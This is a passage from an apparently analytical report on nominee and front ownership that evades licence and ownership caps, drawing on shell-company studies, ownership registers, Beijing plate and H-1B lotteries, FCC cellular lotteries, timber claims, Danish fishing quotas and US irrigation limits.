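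None of the emails mentioned nominees, but 473 replies offered or mentioned a nominee, local or resident director or shareholder. Nielson and Sharman report this as 14 per cent of the 3,373 replies from firms willing to do business, but 75 of the 473 came from firms that refused the customer. Without those, the figure is about 12 per cent. The count also includes some offers that had nothing to do with secrecy. Australian law, for example, requires a resident director, and 20 of the 28 willing firms there mentioned such a service. However, a firm that does not advertise nominees may well supply one on request, so the true availability could be much higher than 12 per cent.

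Firms offered nominee services no more often to customers who insisted on secrecy than to others, so these services seem to be a routine part of the sales pitch. About three fifths of the offers came from firms that also asked for the real owner's photo ID or an in-person visit, which Nielson and Sharman counted as compliant even if nobody had certified the document. In such cases the police could learn the owner's name by questioning the provider, but a licensing official who looked the company up in a public register would see only the nominee.

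Nominee directors are cheap to hire. Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian law firm at the centre of the Panama Papers leak, charged clients $150 a year for one. One of its employees was a nominee director of tens of thousands of companies on a salary of $6,000 a year. A Canadian woman received $100 for each of 200 directorships. In New Zealand, a part-time nominee named Lu Zhang, who earned $15 a signature, was the sole director of a company that had leased a plane carrying North Korean weapons.

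More elaborate services cost more. A provider in Vanuatu offered a "nominee beneficial owner", someone who would pose to the bank as the real owner, for about $2,800 plus half a per cent of the money passing through the account. A Ukrainian provider described using a nominee in a company's early stages and replacing them with the real owner once the business looked promising. An official who checked ownership only when the company applied for a licence would miss that change.

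All these are professional nominees, whom lawyers and company providers supply for a fee under written agreements. Nielson and Sharman briefly distinguish them from informal nominees, a group in which they include relatives, friends and cases of identity theft. In one British case, a Russian man apparently signed company documents three years after his death. Mystery shopping can test only the professional trade, because researchers posing as customers can't email a stranger to hire that person's relatives or friends.

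The experiments therefore show how easily someone can buy concealment, but not how often people use it to hold a licence, because neither study examined a licence register. A $150 director may be enough for a lottery open to any registered company, but not for a scheme that requires a boat and a fishing record. The low prices are still good evidence that paperwork alone will not deter fronting.

### Ownership registers and the 25 per cent line

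A beneficial ownership register is an official list of companies' beneficial owners. When Findley and colleagues ran their original experiment, they knew of only one company registry, Jersey's, that held this information. By April 2020, 81 jurisdictions had laws requiring companies to report it, according to a count that Nielson and Sharman cite.

Many registers use a threshold of more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes. If four people each own exactly a quarter of a company, none crosses it. *Beneficial ownership definitions* (Knobel 2020), a brief for the campaign group Tax Justice Network, points out that the test can also identify the wrong person. If Mary owns 70 per cent of a company and Paul owns 30 per cent, both must register, although Mary can outvote Paul every time. By 2020, four countries, including Argentina and Saudi Arabia, had lowered the threshold to a single share.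 Even that threshold misses a hidden owner who controls a nominee's company without holding shares in it. A 50 per cent ownership test, like the one American regulators have written into export rules, has the same gap.

Knobel's best example comes from China, which bars foreigners from owning companies in industries such as telecommunications and internet platforms. Chinese citizens hold all the shares in the restricted company, while foreign investors own a separate Chinese company that signs contracts with it. The second company makes an interest-free loan secured on the restricted company's assets and takes an option to buy the restricted company at a fixed price. It also holds a power of attorney to vote the shares, and can collect the restricted company's entire pre-tax income as service fees. The foreigners get control and the profit, but the shareholder list would show only eligible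 Chinese owners. Many of these companies disclose the contracts to stock market investors, so they are not secret fronts, but a hidden owner could use the same contracts without disclosing them.

Like the FATF's standard, the British and European definitions cover shares, the right to appoint most of the board, and some form of influence or effective control. Knobel complains that officials and banks tend to apply only the share test, because it is mechanical. Control is also hard to prove even when the facts are known. A Jersey court held that a sheikh had not kept control of a trust, although the trustees had never refused a request from him. Knobel thinks it may be impossible to prove that a relative with no shares or votes is giving the orders, though an investigator at least knows which family to look at.

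He proposes making unregistered contracts unenforceable. A hidden owner who relies on a loan or an option to stop the nominee from keeping the licence would then have to disclose the contract or trust the nominee. The remedy would do little about the fisherman whose wife and brother hold quota for him.

Registers may even increase demand for nominees, because customers may want a stand-in once the law requires a name. Providers in countries with registration laws mentioned nominee services in about 3.2 of every 100 email exchanges, compared with 1.8 elsewhere. But governments may have created registers because their countries already had large nominee industries, and Nielson and Sharman do not claim that either caused the other.

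### The rules in 2026

The FATF tightened its standard in March 2022. Countries must now choose among three approaches to nominees: make them disclose their status and the person they act for, license professional nominees and collect the same information, or ban the use of nominees. They must also assess the risks from foreign companies with a sufficient link to their territory.

The United States, by contrast, has since narrowed its ownership reporting rules. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned at least 25 per cent of them or exercised substantial control. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, and they did not have to name American owners. Someone who sets up a Delaware company to hold a licence can therefore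 stay out of the federal register, and remain hidden unless the licensing agency itself asks who owns the company.

Britain has kept its public register and begun to check identities. Since November 2025 new directors and controlling owners have had to prove who they are, and existing ones have a year to do so. *Closing loopholes in Companies House*, a briefing written while Parliament was debating the reform, noted that the register listed about 4,000 beneficial owners under the age of two, including one not yet born. Identity checks should remove such entries, but they will not expose a real adult who poses as the owner, such as Marina Psyllou, the Cypriot nominee registered as the owner of Savaro, a British company linked to the ammonium nitrate that exploded in Beirut in 2020. The briefing supported an amendment requiring anyone who holds 5 per cent or more of a company as a nominee to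 disclose who they hold it for. Ministers objected that this could cost the economy over £100 million a year and would be hard to enforce. They proposed a power to make regulations on nominees instead.

The European Union's Court of Justice struck down general public access to ownership registers in 2022 on privacy grounds. Legislation passed in 2024 gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists investigating money laundering. A regulation that applies from July 2027 sets the ownership threshold at 25 per cent or more and lets the European Commission lower it for riskier kinds of company. It also requires nominee shareholders and directors to disclose whom they act for.

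A country's formal rules have been a weak guide to what its providers do. Sharman (2014), in a short account of *Global Shell Games*, reports almost no match between a country's FATF rating and the behaviour of its firms. Allred and colleagues found that a country's grade on the FATF's beneficial ownership rule explained less than 4 per cent of the variation in compliance. New Zealand is a more hopeful case. After the weapons scandal, it set up a team of 17 to check providers and investigate suspicious companies, and it required every company to have a resident director. When Nielson and Sharman formed a company there in 2018, local providers would not act as nominee directors, because the law now made them liable.

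## Counting hidden holders in allocation data: number plates, work visas, mobile licences and timberland

To estimate how many licences nominees hold, a researcher needs more than the list of holders. A second set of data helps if hidden holding would affect it, such as data on the cars people drive on rationed number plates. Four American and Chinese schemes have produced such data, which varies considerably in its strength as evidence.

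### Expensive cars on lottery plates

Beijing began rationing number plates in 2011 to curb traffic and pollution. Residents enter a lottery, and a winner may register a car but may not sell the plate. Someone who has not won can pay a winner to register a car in the winner's name. The winner is then the nominee, and the person who drives the car is its hidden owner. At first about one applicant in ten won a plate. In 2014 the city cut the yearly allocation by 40 per cent to 150,000. The South China Morning Post's *Beijing licence plates fetch twice the price of the car* put the highest black-market prices at 200,000 yuan, almost double the price of a Ford Focus, then China's best-selling car.

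Nobody records black-market sales of Beijing licence plates, so Daljord, Pouliot and colleagues (2021), in *The Black Market for Beijing License Plates*, looked for signs of them in car sales. Sales from before 2011 show which cars people bought when anyone could register one. The lottery introduced that year picks winners without regard to income, so if all winners kept their plates, dealers would sell far fewer cars, but the mix of cheap and expensive ones should stay roughly the same. Instead, the mix shifted towards expensive cars, as it would if poorer winners passed their plates to richer drivers.

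The size of the shift gives a minimum for the amount of trade. Divide cars into price bands, and let bᵢ be the share of sales in band i before the lottery and aᵢ the share afterwards. The smallest share of sales that must have moved between bands is

½ Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.

Suppose cheap, mid-priced and expensive cars made up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of sales before the lottery, and 40, 30 and 30 per cent afterwards. At least 10 per cent of the plates must then have ended up on more expensive cars than a random draw would have produced. Daljord and colleagues used a more refined version of this calculation, called optimal transport, which can ignore small price differences. They also allowed for the change over the same period in Tianjin, a neighbouring city that did not yet ration plates, because buyers everywhere might have been switching to more expensive cars.

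They concluded that at least 11 per cent of the plates were traded illegally. The city issued about 250,000 plates a year before the 2014 cut, so 11 per cent would be about 27,000 a year. The true figure could be much higher, because the method misses trades that don't change the mix of cars sold, such as when a winner who would have bought a cheap car sells the plate to someone who also buys a cheap car.

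Other effects could push the estimate up, however. A household that expects to get only one plate in ten years may well buy a better car than it would have in 2010. The comparison with Tianjin does not remove this effect, because people there could still buy a second car freely. People who enter a lottery may also differ from those who bought cars before it existed. The 11 per cent is therefore a minimum only if winners who kept their plates chose much the same cars as earlier buyers.

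What counts as a trade is also unclear. If a retired father enters a plate lottery so that his son can have a car, the son may be a hidden owner, but no money changes hands and the family might describe the car as shared. Car prices would reveal this arrangement only if the son bought a more expensive car than the father would have chosen.

Daljord and colleagues also estimated that when a plate passes through the black market to someone who values it more, transaction costs use up between 61 and 82 per cent of the gain. These costs plausibly include the effort of finding a partner, the legal risk and the risk that the winner, who legally owns the car, will keep it. The finding weakens the argument that fronting repairs a bad allocation.

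The study does not show that anyone accumulated many plates. Most drivers want one car, so 27,000 illegal trades could mean nearly 27,000 hidden owners. A hire company that controlled thousands of plates through strangers would affect the car market much as thousands of separate families would.

### Drawing workers instead of registrations

The American H-1B visa lets employers hire foreigners for skilled jobs, and the law limits most private employers to a combined 85,000 new visas a year. Since 2020 employers have entered the visa lottery by filing a short electronic registration for each worker they want to hire. An employer could register a worker only once, but several employers could register the same person. Until 2024 the lottery selected registrations rather than workers, so a worker with five registrations had five chances.

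In the draw for fiscal 2024, officials eventually selected about a quarter of all registrations, so a worker with one registration had roughly a 25 per cent chance and a worker with five had about 76 per cent. Each registration cost $10, so a few cooperating companies could improve a worker's odds cheaply. These companies resembled nominees in that each lent its name to an extra entry for the same person. The comparison is loose, because some workers had several genuine job offers.

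The draw for fiscal 2025, held in March 2024, selected workers rather than registrations. Each registration had to give details of the worker's passport or travel document. *H-1B Electronic Registration Process* (2026), from the immigration agency USCIS, explains that every employer that registered a selected worker may file a visa petition. Additional registrations can still give a worker a choice of employers, but they no longer improve the odds of selection. The official counts of eligible registrations are below.

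| Fiscal year | All eligible registrations | For workers with one registration | For workers with several | Share for workers with several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 269,424 | 241,299 | 28,125 | 10% |
| 2022 | 301,447 | 211,304 | 90,143 | 30% |
| 2023 | 474,421 | 309,241 | 165,180 | 35% |
| 2024 | 758,994 | 350,103 | 408,891 | 54% |
| 2025 | 470,342 | 423,028 | 47,314 | 10% |
| 2026 | 343,981 | 336,153 | 7,828 | 2% |

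Registrations for workers who had more than one fell by 88 per cent in the first year of the new rule. The number of people seeking visas barely changed, from about 446,000 to 442,000, so weaker demand does not explain the fall. In fiscal 2024 about 96,000 workers had more than one registration, and they averaged more than four each. A year later about 19,000 did, with two or three each. The fee was still $10, so the fall probably happened because extra entries no longer improved a worker's chances.

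The further drop in fiscal 2026 is harder to interpret because the fee rose to $215 that year. Registrations for workers with only one employer also fell, by about a fifth. Some employers may have decided that an ordinary application was no longer worth the money, and demand for foreign workers may have changed for other reasons.

The fall from 408,891 to 47,314 registrations shows how strongly people respond to the unit of selection, but the difference of about 360,000 is not a count of fraudulent registrations. Some workers with two honest offers may have stopped asking the second employer to register them once it no longer helped. The agency had also warned in 2023 that companies seemed to be working together to gain an unfair advantage, and it began fraud investigations, which probably deterred some of them. The table doesn't distinguish five companies with one secret owner from five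 separate employers that wanted the same engineer, so it is much weaker evidence of who controlled the entries.

Counting people worked here because only the worker who wins a visa can use it, and that worker has to move to the United States and do the job. A passport number is therefore enough to link all the entries made for one worker. It would not reveal a staffing business that registered 500 different workers through 50 apparently independent companies. But such a business has less reason to hide than a fisherman at a quota cap, because the H-1B lottery does not limit how many workers one employer may win.

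The rules changed again for fiscal 2027. According to USCIS's *FY 2027 H-1B Cap Initial Registration Period Opens on March 4*, the draw still selects individual workers but now favours those with higher skills and pay. A worker whose job is at the highest of four wage levels is entered four times, and one at the lowest level is entered once. If several employers register the same worker at different levels, the lowest level counts, so an extra registration can reduce the worker's chances. The weakness is now the wage level, which an employer might overstate.

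The law firm Cozen O'Connor's *FY2027 H-1B Lottery Registration Period Announced* gives the fee for that season as $215 per worker. Another law firm, Fredrikson, noted that a selected employer might also have to pay $100,000 under a presidential proclamation before filing its petition. Only winners face the larger charge, so it reduces the value of winning without changing the cost of entering. USCIS announced on 31 March, in *FY 2027 H-1B Initial Registration Selection Process Completed* (2026), that it had still received enough registrations to fill the quota. With the wage weighting and the possible $100,000 charge both in force, any later change in multiple registrations would be weak evidence of the effect of counting people.

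### Nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licences

The American cellular lotteries of the 1980s also limited people to one entry per market. They still attracted nearly 400,000 applications, and the growth in applications shows how much the cost of applying had deterred people.

The FCC divided the country into 734 markets with two licences in each, one for a local telephone company and one for an outsider. It awarded licences in the first 30 markets through comparative hearings, which by some estimates cost an applicant several hundred thousand dollars. In May 1984 it decided to use lotteries for the rest. Gregson, in *Cellular licenses*, gives the number of applications in each round, and the averages per market are calculated from those numbers.

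| Markets, by size | What applicants expected when they filed | Applications | Average per market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | Hearing | nearly 200 | 7 |
| 31–60 | Hearing | over 350 | 12 |
| 61–90 | Hearing | over 550 | 18 |
| 91–120 | Lottery | over 5,100 | 170 |

Interest was already growing as the markets got smaller, but the ninefold jump came when applicants knew that a lottery would decide. It came even though the licences in markets 91 to 120 were presumably worth less than those in larger cities. In 1986 the last round of urban markets drew more than 37,000 applications.

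To enter, an applicant still had to show on paper that it could finance, build and run a telephone system. Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, writes that thousands of such "companies" appeared with the help of application mills, which prepared the engineering and financial documents. Once a mill had designed a system for one customer, it could copy the design for thousands of others, so the requirement raised the cost of entry much less than the FCC must have hoped.

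Most customers of the mills were probably not nominees. They paid a fee, and if they won they owned the licence. Gregson mentions a plumber, an accountant, an estate agent and a welder who won with no intention of building anything. Winners could sell to a telephone company, and many did. New America's *The Art of Spectrum Lobbying* (2007) describes dentists and lawyers entering through partnerships that sought hundreds of licences. It also mentions the December 1989 draw for Cape Cod, whose winners sold the licence to Southwestern Bell, a telephone company, for a reported $41 million. Anyone who wanted a licence could wait for the draw and buy from the winner, so they had little need for secret contracts with 1,000 strangers.

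Applicants came closest to hidden ownership when they formed coalitions. Each member entered separately, and all agreed that a winner would keep a majority stake and share the rest among the others, sometimes hundreds of them. This got around the limit of one entry per person, because each member had a private interest in everyone else's application.

Yet joining a coalition did not raise an applicant's expected winnings. Telephone companies usually settled among themselves over the licence reserved for them, so nearly all the applications were for the other licence, an average of about 570 in each of the 704 lottery markets. A lone entrant in such a market had about a 0.2 per cent chance of winning the whole licence, while a member of a 100-person coalition had about a 17.5 per cent chance of getting something, usually a small share. Coalitions insured their members against losing, which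 may have attracted more applicants, but they divided the profits of a licence among many people and did not help one person accumulate licences.

The FCC began a case against some of these coalitions in 1991. A 1992 FCC order shows that rival applicants, under names such as the Committee for a Fair Lottery and Applicants Against Lottery Abuses, asked the agency to dismiss or delay other applications because they suspected sharing agreements. Losing applicants had an obvious reason to look for such agreements, which may be why these came to light. According to RCR Wireless' *FCC Grants RSA Permits Once Called Lottery Scam*, the judge in the case had called the scheme a massive scam, but the FCC later granted permits to applicants who had been part of it. A later FCC document lists four rural markets that still had no licence holder more than a decade after the lotteries because the FCC had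 disqualified the original winner.

In *The Cost of Rent-Seeking* (1993), Thomas Hazlett and Robert Michaels estimated that applicants wasted between $500 million and $1 billion pursuing the licences, or roughly $1,250 to $2,500 per application. Hazlett later added that the Treasury lost several times as much by giving the licences away. If so, applicants used up only part of the licences' value in competing for them, and winners kept a good deal of it. One reason may be that the limit on entries, though people could get around it, kept speculators from filing so many applications that one more would barely have been worth its cost.

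Some of that spending was profit for the mills, which is a transfer rather than waste. The estimate also covers everyone who took part, both honest gamblers and coalition members, so it measures the cost of the lottery and does not show how many licences had hidden owners.

### The cost of getting round a 160-acre limit

In the nineteenth century, Congress wanted public land to go to small settlers, so the main land laws limited each person to 160 acres. Under the Timber and Stone Act of 1878, a buyer also had to swear that the land was for personal use and that nobody else had a deal to acquire it. Lumber companies wanted much larger tracts, so their agents paid people known as entrymen to file claims, swear the oath and then sign over the title, much as Australian graziers used dummy selectors.

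Libecap and Johnson (1979), in *Property Rights, Nineteenth-Century Federal Timber Policy, and the Conservation Movement*, argue that the acreage limit was itself the problem. Logging was cheaper on a large scale, but a company could not lawfully assemble enough public land under these laws. It could, however, buy land that the government had already given to railways. Frederick Weyerhaeuser, a timber magnate, bought more than 900,000 acres directly from the Northern Pacific Railroad. He would have needed at least 5,625 entrymen to assemble the same area from 160-acre claims.

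Libecap and Johnson estimated the resources companies used up in evading the law. They took the number of claims at six land offices between 1881 and 1907 from official reports, worked out the added cost of a fraudulent claim, and assumed that half of all claims were fraudulent. The total was $16.7 million, while the government received $12.7 million from sales. They left out bribes, which are transfers rather than resources used up.

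The estimated cost is proportional to the share of claims that were fraudulent, which is assumed to be half. If a quarter were fraudulent, the cost would be about $8.4 million. It would exceed the government's receipts only if the share were above 38 per cent. Officials at the time complained about widespread fraud, but we can't infer the rate from their complaints or from this calculation, which only shows how much evasion would have cost at a given rate.

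They also found that across California, Oregon and Washington from 1891 to 1915, people acquired more land under the Timber and Stone Act in years when the price of standing timber rose. Price changes and the previous year's total together accounted for about half of the variation. This fits a model in which companies wait until the timber is valuable enough to cover the cost of fraud. But honest settlers would also find timber claims more attractive when prices rose, so the pattern cannot distinguish fraudulent claims from honest ones.

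Libecap and Johnson argue that the delay also led to timber theft, because the forest had no private owner to guard it while evasion was too expensive to be worthwhile. Conservationists cited fraud and theft as reasons for keeping forests in public hands, whereas Libecap and Johnson blame the land laws for both. An auction of large tracts would have removed most of the need for entrymen. It would also have abandoned the aim of reserving land for small owners, an aim to which Libecap and Johnson assign no value in their accounting.

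Enforcement does not seem to have stopped many claims. Libecap and Johnson note that Timber and Stone claims were extremely likely to succeed. In the profit condition, p was therefore very small, and the main expenses were finding entrymen, paying them and taking each claim through the land office.

### Why some hidden holding leaves a trace

All four schemes counted people, but only the H-1B visa lottery gained much protection against hidden holders by doing so. Beijing's number-plate lottery drew individual residents, the cellular lotteries accepted one entry per citizen in each market, and the land laws gave each person one claim. In these three schemes, people who qualified could then pass the benefit to someone else, whereas the visa stayed with the worker. An authority that wants to copy the H-1B reform therefore needs to check whether the person it counts will also use the right.

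The cases also differ in what a researcher could compare with the official record.

| Scheme | Evidence beyond the list of holders | What it supports | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing plates | Prices of cars sold before and after rationing | At least 11% of plates traded | Winners may buy better cars for other reasons |
| H-1B visas | Several registrations linked to one worker | An 88% fall when extra entries stopped helping | Genuine job offers look like coordinated ones |
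| Cellular licences | Applications by round, and later sales | $500 million to $1 billion spent on applying | Most applicants may have had no hidden owner |
| Timberland | Claims, sales and the cost of evasion | $16.7 million lost if half the claims were fraudulent | Nobody measured the fraudulent share |

The best evidence of actual hidden holding comes from Beijing. A lottery for number plates should not have changed the mix of car prices, so a change suggests that plates reached people who hadn't won them. The method would work for other rationed rights only where holders use them differently and those differences are recorded. It also needs figures from before the rationing began, which an authority can't collect afterwards.

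The visa counts rest on weaker assumptions but measure something narrower. Officials could link the registrations because each one named the worker who would benefit, whereas a nominee's application omits the name of the person who benefits. If every fishing application had to name the person who would receive the profit, and applicants told the truth, counting duplicates would expose the hidden owners. But applicants who use nominees have a strong reason to lie, so the authority would need another way to link applications, such as a shared bank account or a common buyer of the catch.

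Hidden owners of land and cellular licences were easier to trace because they often wanted the title eventually. A lumber company needed secure ownership before it invested in a mill or a railway, and a telephone company had to register as the licence holder before it ran a network in its own name. Their purchases therefore entered public records. A researcher could count how many claims ended up with one company, but would still have to prove that the parties had agreed on the transfer before the entryman swore the oath. A buyer who made the first offer a week after the oath had not broken the rule against prior agreements, and the deed would look the same.

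## What public auditors found behind ownership caps in fishing and irrigation

A public auditor can demand the files behind a list of licence holders and compare one agency's records with another's. Denmark's national audit office did this for fishing quotas in 2017. A few years later, the country's best-known quota owner stood trial over alleged front companies. In the United States, auditors had already studied large farms that had been split up on paper to keep their subsidised irrigation water.

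### A limit that parliament never defined

Before 2003 most Danish fishing boats were rationed, for example to a fixed amount of fish per week or month, and there were too many boats for the available fish. In 2002 parliament voted to make quotas tradable, starting with herring. Mackerel and the species used for fishmeal and oil followed in 2004, and cod, plaice and other table fish in 2007. The active fleet shrank from 1,509 vessels in 2001 to 544 in 2015, and fishermen's total earnings rose, as parliament had hoped.

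Parliament also wanted to prevent quotas from becoming too concentrated, but it never defined how much concentration was too much. According to the national audit office's report on quota concentration (Rigsrevisionen, *Beretning om kvotekoncentrationen i dansk fiskeri*, 2017), the fisheries ministry never set a figure either. Instead, the ministry issued a series of ownership caps. For herring, mackerel and industrial fish, the caps allowed the following:

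| Period | Main limits | Fewest possible owners of the whole quota |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2005 | Four vessels per owner | One person or company |
| 2005–2012 | Four vessels per owner, 10% of the quota per vessel | Three people or companies |
| 2012–2014 | 10% per vessel, and 10% per person for some species | One company with ten owners |
| 2014–2017 | 10% of the combined quota per person | Ten people, who could all share one company |

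The ministry decided not to cap companies because a large company could split into several smaller ones with the same owners. This is a good objection to a cap that counts each company separately, but not to one that adds related companies together, as Iceland's had done since 1998. The ministry knew about the Icelandic rule but left it out of the material it gave to the politicians who had asked for options.

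The caps also became looser in ways that were hard to notice. The ministry refused the industry's request to raise the 10 per cent limit to 15 per cent, but in 2009 it merged the separate limits for different species into a single limit of 10 per cent of the combined quota. In 2017 the entire North Sea herring quota was about 9 per cent of that total, so one owner could in principle hold all of it.

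Merging the limits also made a holder's percentage depend on the size of fish stocks. Suppose a fisherman owns none of the sandeel quota and 15 per cent of everything else, which gives him 10 per cent of all quota. If scientists advise against any sandeel fishing the next year, his share rises to 15 per cent although he has bought nothing.

In 2014 the ministry began calculating shares from the three-year average of the quota left after international swaps, rather than from Denmark's allocation at the start of the year. A fisherman close to the cap could then swap fish that counted towards it for foreign mackerel that did not.

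### Two thirds of the quota in 16 names

Rigsrevisionen calculated that the 16 largest holders of herring, mackerel and industrial quota held 53 per cent of the total in April 2012, 60 per cent at the end of 2013 and nearly 67 per cent in March 2017. By then the 16 had grouped themselves into ten companies. For table fish, the ten largest holders in each fishery held an average of 40 per cent of the quota in 2011 and 47 per cent in 2017. Seven to ten people held practically all of Denmark's deep-water shrimp quotas before the ministry introduced a 10 per cent cap in 2016.

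The auditors warned that the first set of figures cannot be compared directly because the method changed in 2014. But about half of the increase came before that change. The new method probably made shares look smaller, because the quota after swaps is usually larger than the initial quota, so the real increase may have been greater than published.

Most of this concentration was possible without nominees. The sixteen people who held two thirds of the quota averaged about 4 per cent each, well below the 10 per cent cap. The ministry said that only one holder exceeded the cap, with official permission, and that all the others were far under it. Any hidden ownership would make the true concentration higher than these figures show, and the register could not have revealed it.

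### Boats that changed hands on the wrong date

Danish quota is registered to a vessel, so whoever owns the vessel owns the quota. The auditors examined quota trades made between 2012 and 2016 by 12 companies close to the caps, and compared the ministry's vessel register with the maritime authority's. Ownership dates often differed between the two. The ministry had no written rule on which date counted and accepted whatever date the buyer and seller put on the form.

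A fisherman at the cap could exploit this by buying a vessel with quota in January, recording the purchase with the maritime authority, and telling the ministry that he had taken over in June. Until June the ministry would count the quota as the seller's. If he resold the quota in May, the ministry would see him acquire a vessel without quota. For those months the seller would be acting as a nominee, at least on paper. Rigsrevisionen saw several cases in which the ministry had received a takeover date later than the true one, sometimes by months, but did not establish how many were deliberate.

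Some of the ministry's mistakes had no obvious connection with evasion. For almost two years it listed the wrong company as the owner of one vessel. It accepted trades from that vessel after the listed company had ceased to exist, and the signatures on 115 trade registrations did not belong to the listed owner. The ministry also allowed a fisherman to buy quota beyond his limit and did not notice for over three years. The excess quota could have earned him around 2 million kroner in 2015 and 2016.

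Registered fishermen had to own at least two thirds of a Danish fishing company, but the company did not have to name the owners of the remaining third. In 2012 the ministry did not know who owned nearly 10 per cent of Danish quota. By 2016 the share with unknown owners had fallen to 1.75 per cent, which could still matter if it belonged to someone near the cap.

The auditors abandoned a full count after seeing how poor the records were. They had also picked the companies with the strongest incentive to break the rules, so their results show that some holders exceeded the caps, but not how common this was across the industry.

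### Two signs of nominees

In Danish quota pools, fishermen rent quota to one another during the year and a manager keeps the accounts. One pool's accounts recorded some transfers as between vessels with the same owner, but the maritime register listed different owners. The pool said it used this label for any transfer where it did not collect payment, and its staff never checked who owned the boats. The auditors still considered the entries a sign of nominee ownership, because an independent owner would normally charge for valuable quota. The pool pointed out that the two fishermen could have settled the rent privately.

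The other, stronger sign involved a company that the police were already investigating. According to the business register, its owner held 100 per cent of the shares but none of the votes. The votes had gone to another company along with a pledge of the shares, a form of security that normally takes control away from the borrower. Danish law required voting power in a fishing company to match share ownership so that fishermen kept control.

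When the auditors pointed this out, the ministry asked the company's lawyer, who replied that registering the pledge was a mistake. The ministry accepted the answer, although the pledge had remained in the company's own ownership records through three changes of owner. The police had closed their investigation in early 2017, partly because the ministry had told them that nobody had committed a punishable breach of the fishing rules.

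The ministry had given parliament similar assurances in 2015, after a television programme about "quota kings". The ministry reported that a fisherman in the programme had broken no ownership rule, but it had ordered him to sell excess quota the year before, and a table it sent to parliament showed that he was over the cap for another species.

### The Kjeldsen case

In December 2021 a court in Holstebro convicted Henning Kjeldsen, one of Denmark's largest quota owners, of using front companies to hold more quota than the caps allowed. It fined him 54 million kroner. According to Maritimedanmark.dk's *Storfisker frikendt i Vestre Landsret*, the court also fined his co-defendants up to 4.7 million kroner and their advisers up to 3 million, and ordered the confiscation of more than 100 million kroner. Sigurjón Thórðarson, the critic of Iceland's quota holders, praised this verdict as an example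 of Danish toughness.

The appeal court, Landsretten, acquitted all the defendants in 2022. It concluded that the law allowed no punishment for what the prosecutors alleged, so it never decided whether Kjeldsen was the real owner of the companies.

The court relied on how the ministry had worded the caps. A general clause in the regulation allowed fines for breaking its provisions but did not list which ones. Other provisions forbade certain conduct, whereas the caps were conditions for registering a transfer. The agency would order a holder who exceeded them to comply within three months, and the holder could lawfully keep fishing the excess in the meantime. The agency would withdraw or reduce the excess only if the holder did nothing. A separate clause made it punishable to ignore an order, but the agency had never given the defendants one.

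Official statements supported the same conclusion. In 2015 the minister told parliament that exceeding the caps did not carry a fine and that fines were unnecessary. The notes to a 2017 bill repeated that there was no criminal liability. The prosecution could cite the notes to a later bill, which stated that fines were possible, but the judges gave more weight to the earlier statements. A clear ban on owning too much quota came on 30 October 2018, about six weeks after the last transfer in the indictment.

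The acquittal exposed a gap in the law's penalties and did not resolve the factual dispute over control. The gap was especially serious in nominee cases, because the agency could order a sale only after it had discovered the excess, which nominees are used to hide. Even then, the hidden owner could keep the past profits and had three months to sell, so Danish law had been about as lenient as the Icelandic practice that Sigurjón Thórðarson was complaining about.

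The prosecution did not seek permission to appeal further. FiskerForum reported that Kjeldsen had by then sold his quotas and vessels, including one still under construction in Spain. His company later claimed 49.7 million kroner in compensation, about 46 million of it for lawyers, according to Nordsøposten. The Holstebro court held that the criminal case had violated the defendants' human rights. It awarded 7 million kroner to the company, 150,000 to Kjeldsen, and between 30,000 and 150,000 each to six other men. Maritimedanmark.dk's *Dom i sag om millionerstatninger til fiskere* quoted the prosecutor as considering an appeal against the award.

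### Who counts as related

Parliament changed the law in December 2018 to cap companies as well as people. The bill, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af fiskeriloven* (Ministeren for fiskeri og ligestilling, 2018), defined controlling influence as the ability to affect another party's financial or operating decisions, directly or indirectly, through economic dealings. Detailed rules that took effect in July 2021 are meant to stop companies from getting around the caps by lending money or providing security.

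Iceland's cap on related holders instead looks at ownership and at whether one company can control another, and it leaves open the loophole for stakes below half. FiskerForum reports Sigurjón Thórðarson's example of a large operator that got back under the cap by moving quota to a second company, although the same man owned most of both. The Danish definition would make it easier to catch a processor that owned no shares in a fisherman's company but had lent it the money to buy its quota. But read literally, that definition would also cover a bank that requires a borrower to ask before buying a new boat, so officials have to judge which loans amount to control.

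The Danish agency now has a team that examines ownership and a computer system that lists breaches every day. In October 2021 Rigsrevisionen (2021) said it was satisfied with both and with the new rules for calculating concentration, but it kept open the question of when the agency could grant exemptions. Less than a year later, in an internal email titled *Praksis for kvotekoncentrationsudregninger indtil d. 1. januar 2023*, Højlund (2022) passed on the ministry's view that the agency's calculations did not follow the wording of the regulation. The agency publicly admitted the error in June 2023. Some holders turned out to be over the caps, partly because officials had used the faulty method to set them. The government has since proposed keeping the caps and updating the figures behind them.

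Under the present rules, someone who buys too much quota must sell the excess without undue delay once the agency orders it. If outside events caused the excess, the holder has until the end of the following year. DFPO, a fishermen's producer organisation, had argued against forced sales when a holder exceeded a 4 per cent limit only because the available quota had changed. Criminal penalties have been rare and small. In the first years after 2019, the agency reported one breach of the overall caps to the police, which led to a fine of 19,000 kroner.

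### One farm, 15 landholdings

Owners can get around a cap without hiding anything, as the American irrigation limit shows. Federal dams and canals supply water to farms in the western states for less than it costs the government. The Reclamation Reform Act of 1982 raised the old limit of 160 acres and generally let each person or small company receive subsidised water for up to 960 acres of owned or leased land. Land held in a trust counted towards its beneficiaries' limits.

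The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 1989 that some large farms had reorganised to fit the new limit. In its most striking example, a 12,345-acre cotton farm became 15 landholdings through 18 partnerships, 24 corporations and 11 trusts. The holdings averaged about 820 acres, which was below the limit, but they still operated as one farm. If one landholder had held it all, more than 11,000 acres would have been over the limit.

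The owners could do this because the law counted land that someone owned or leased, not land that a company farmed for a fee. As long as each landholder bore the financial risk of the crop, one manager could plant, water and harvest all 15 holdings without any of the acreage counting as the manager's own.

In 1990 the GAO examined a larger case, in which J.G. Boswell, a Californian cotton company, had sold a ranch of about 23,000 acres to a trust for 326 of its employees. Each employee's share was roughly 71 acres, well below the limit. If the employees really received the farm's profits, they were not nominees in the full sense. But management of the land remained as concentrated as before. Whether the arrangement defeated the law depends on whether Congress meant the cap to spread income or to support small farms.

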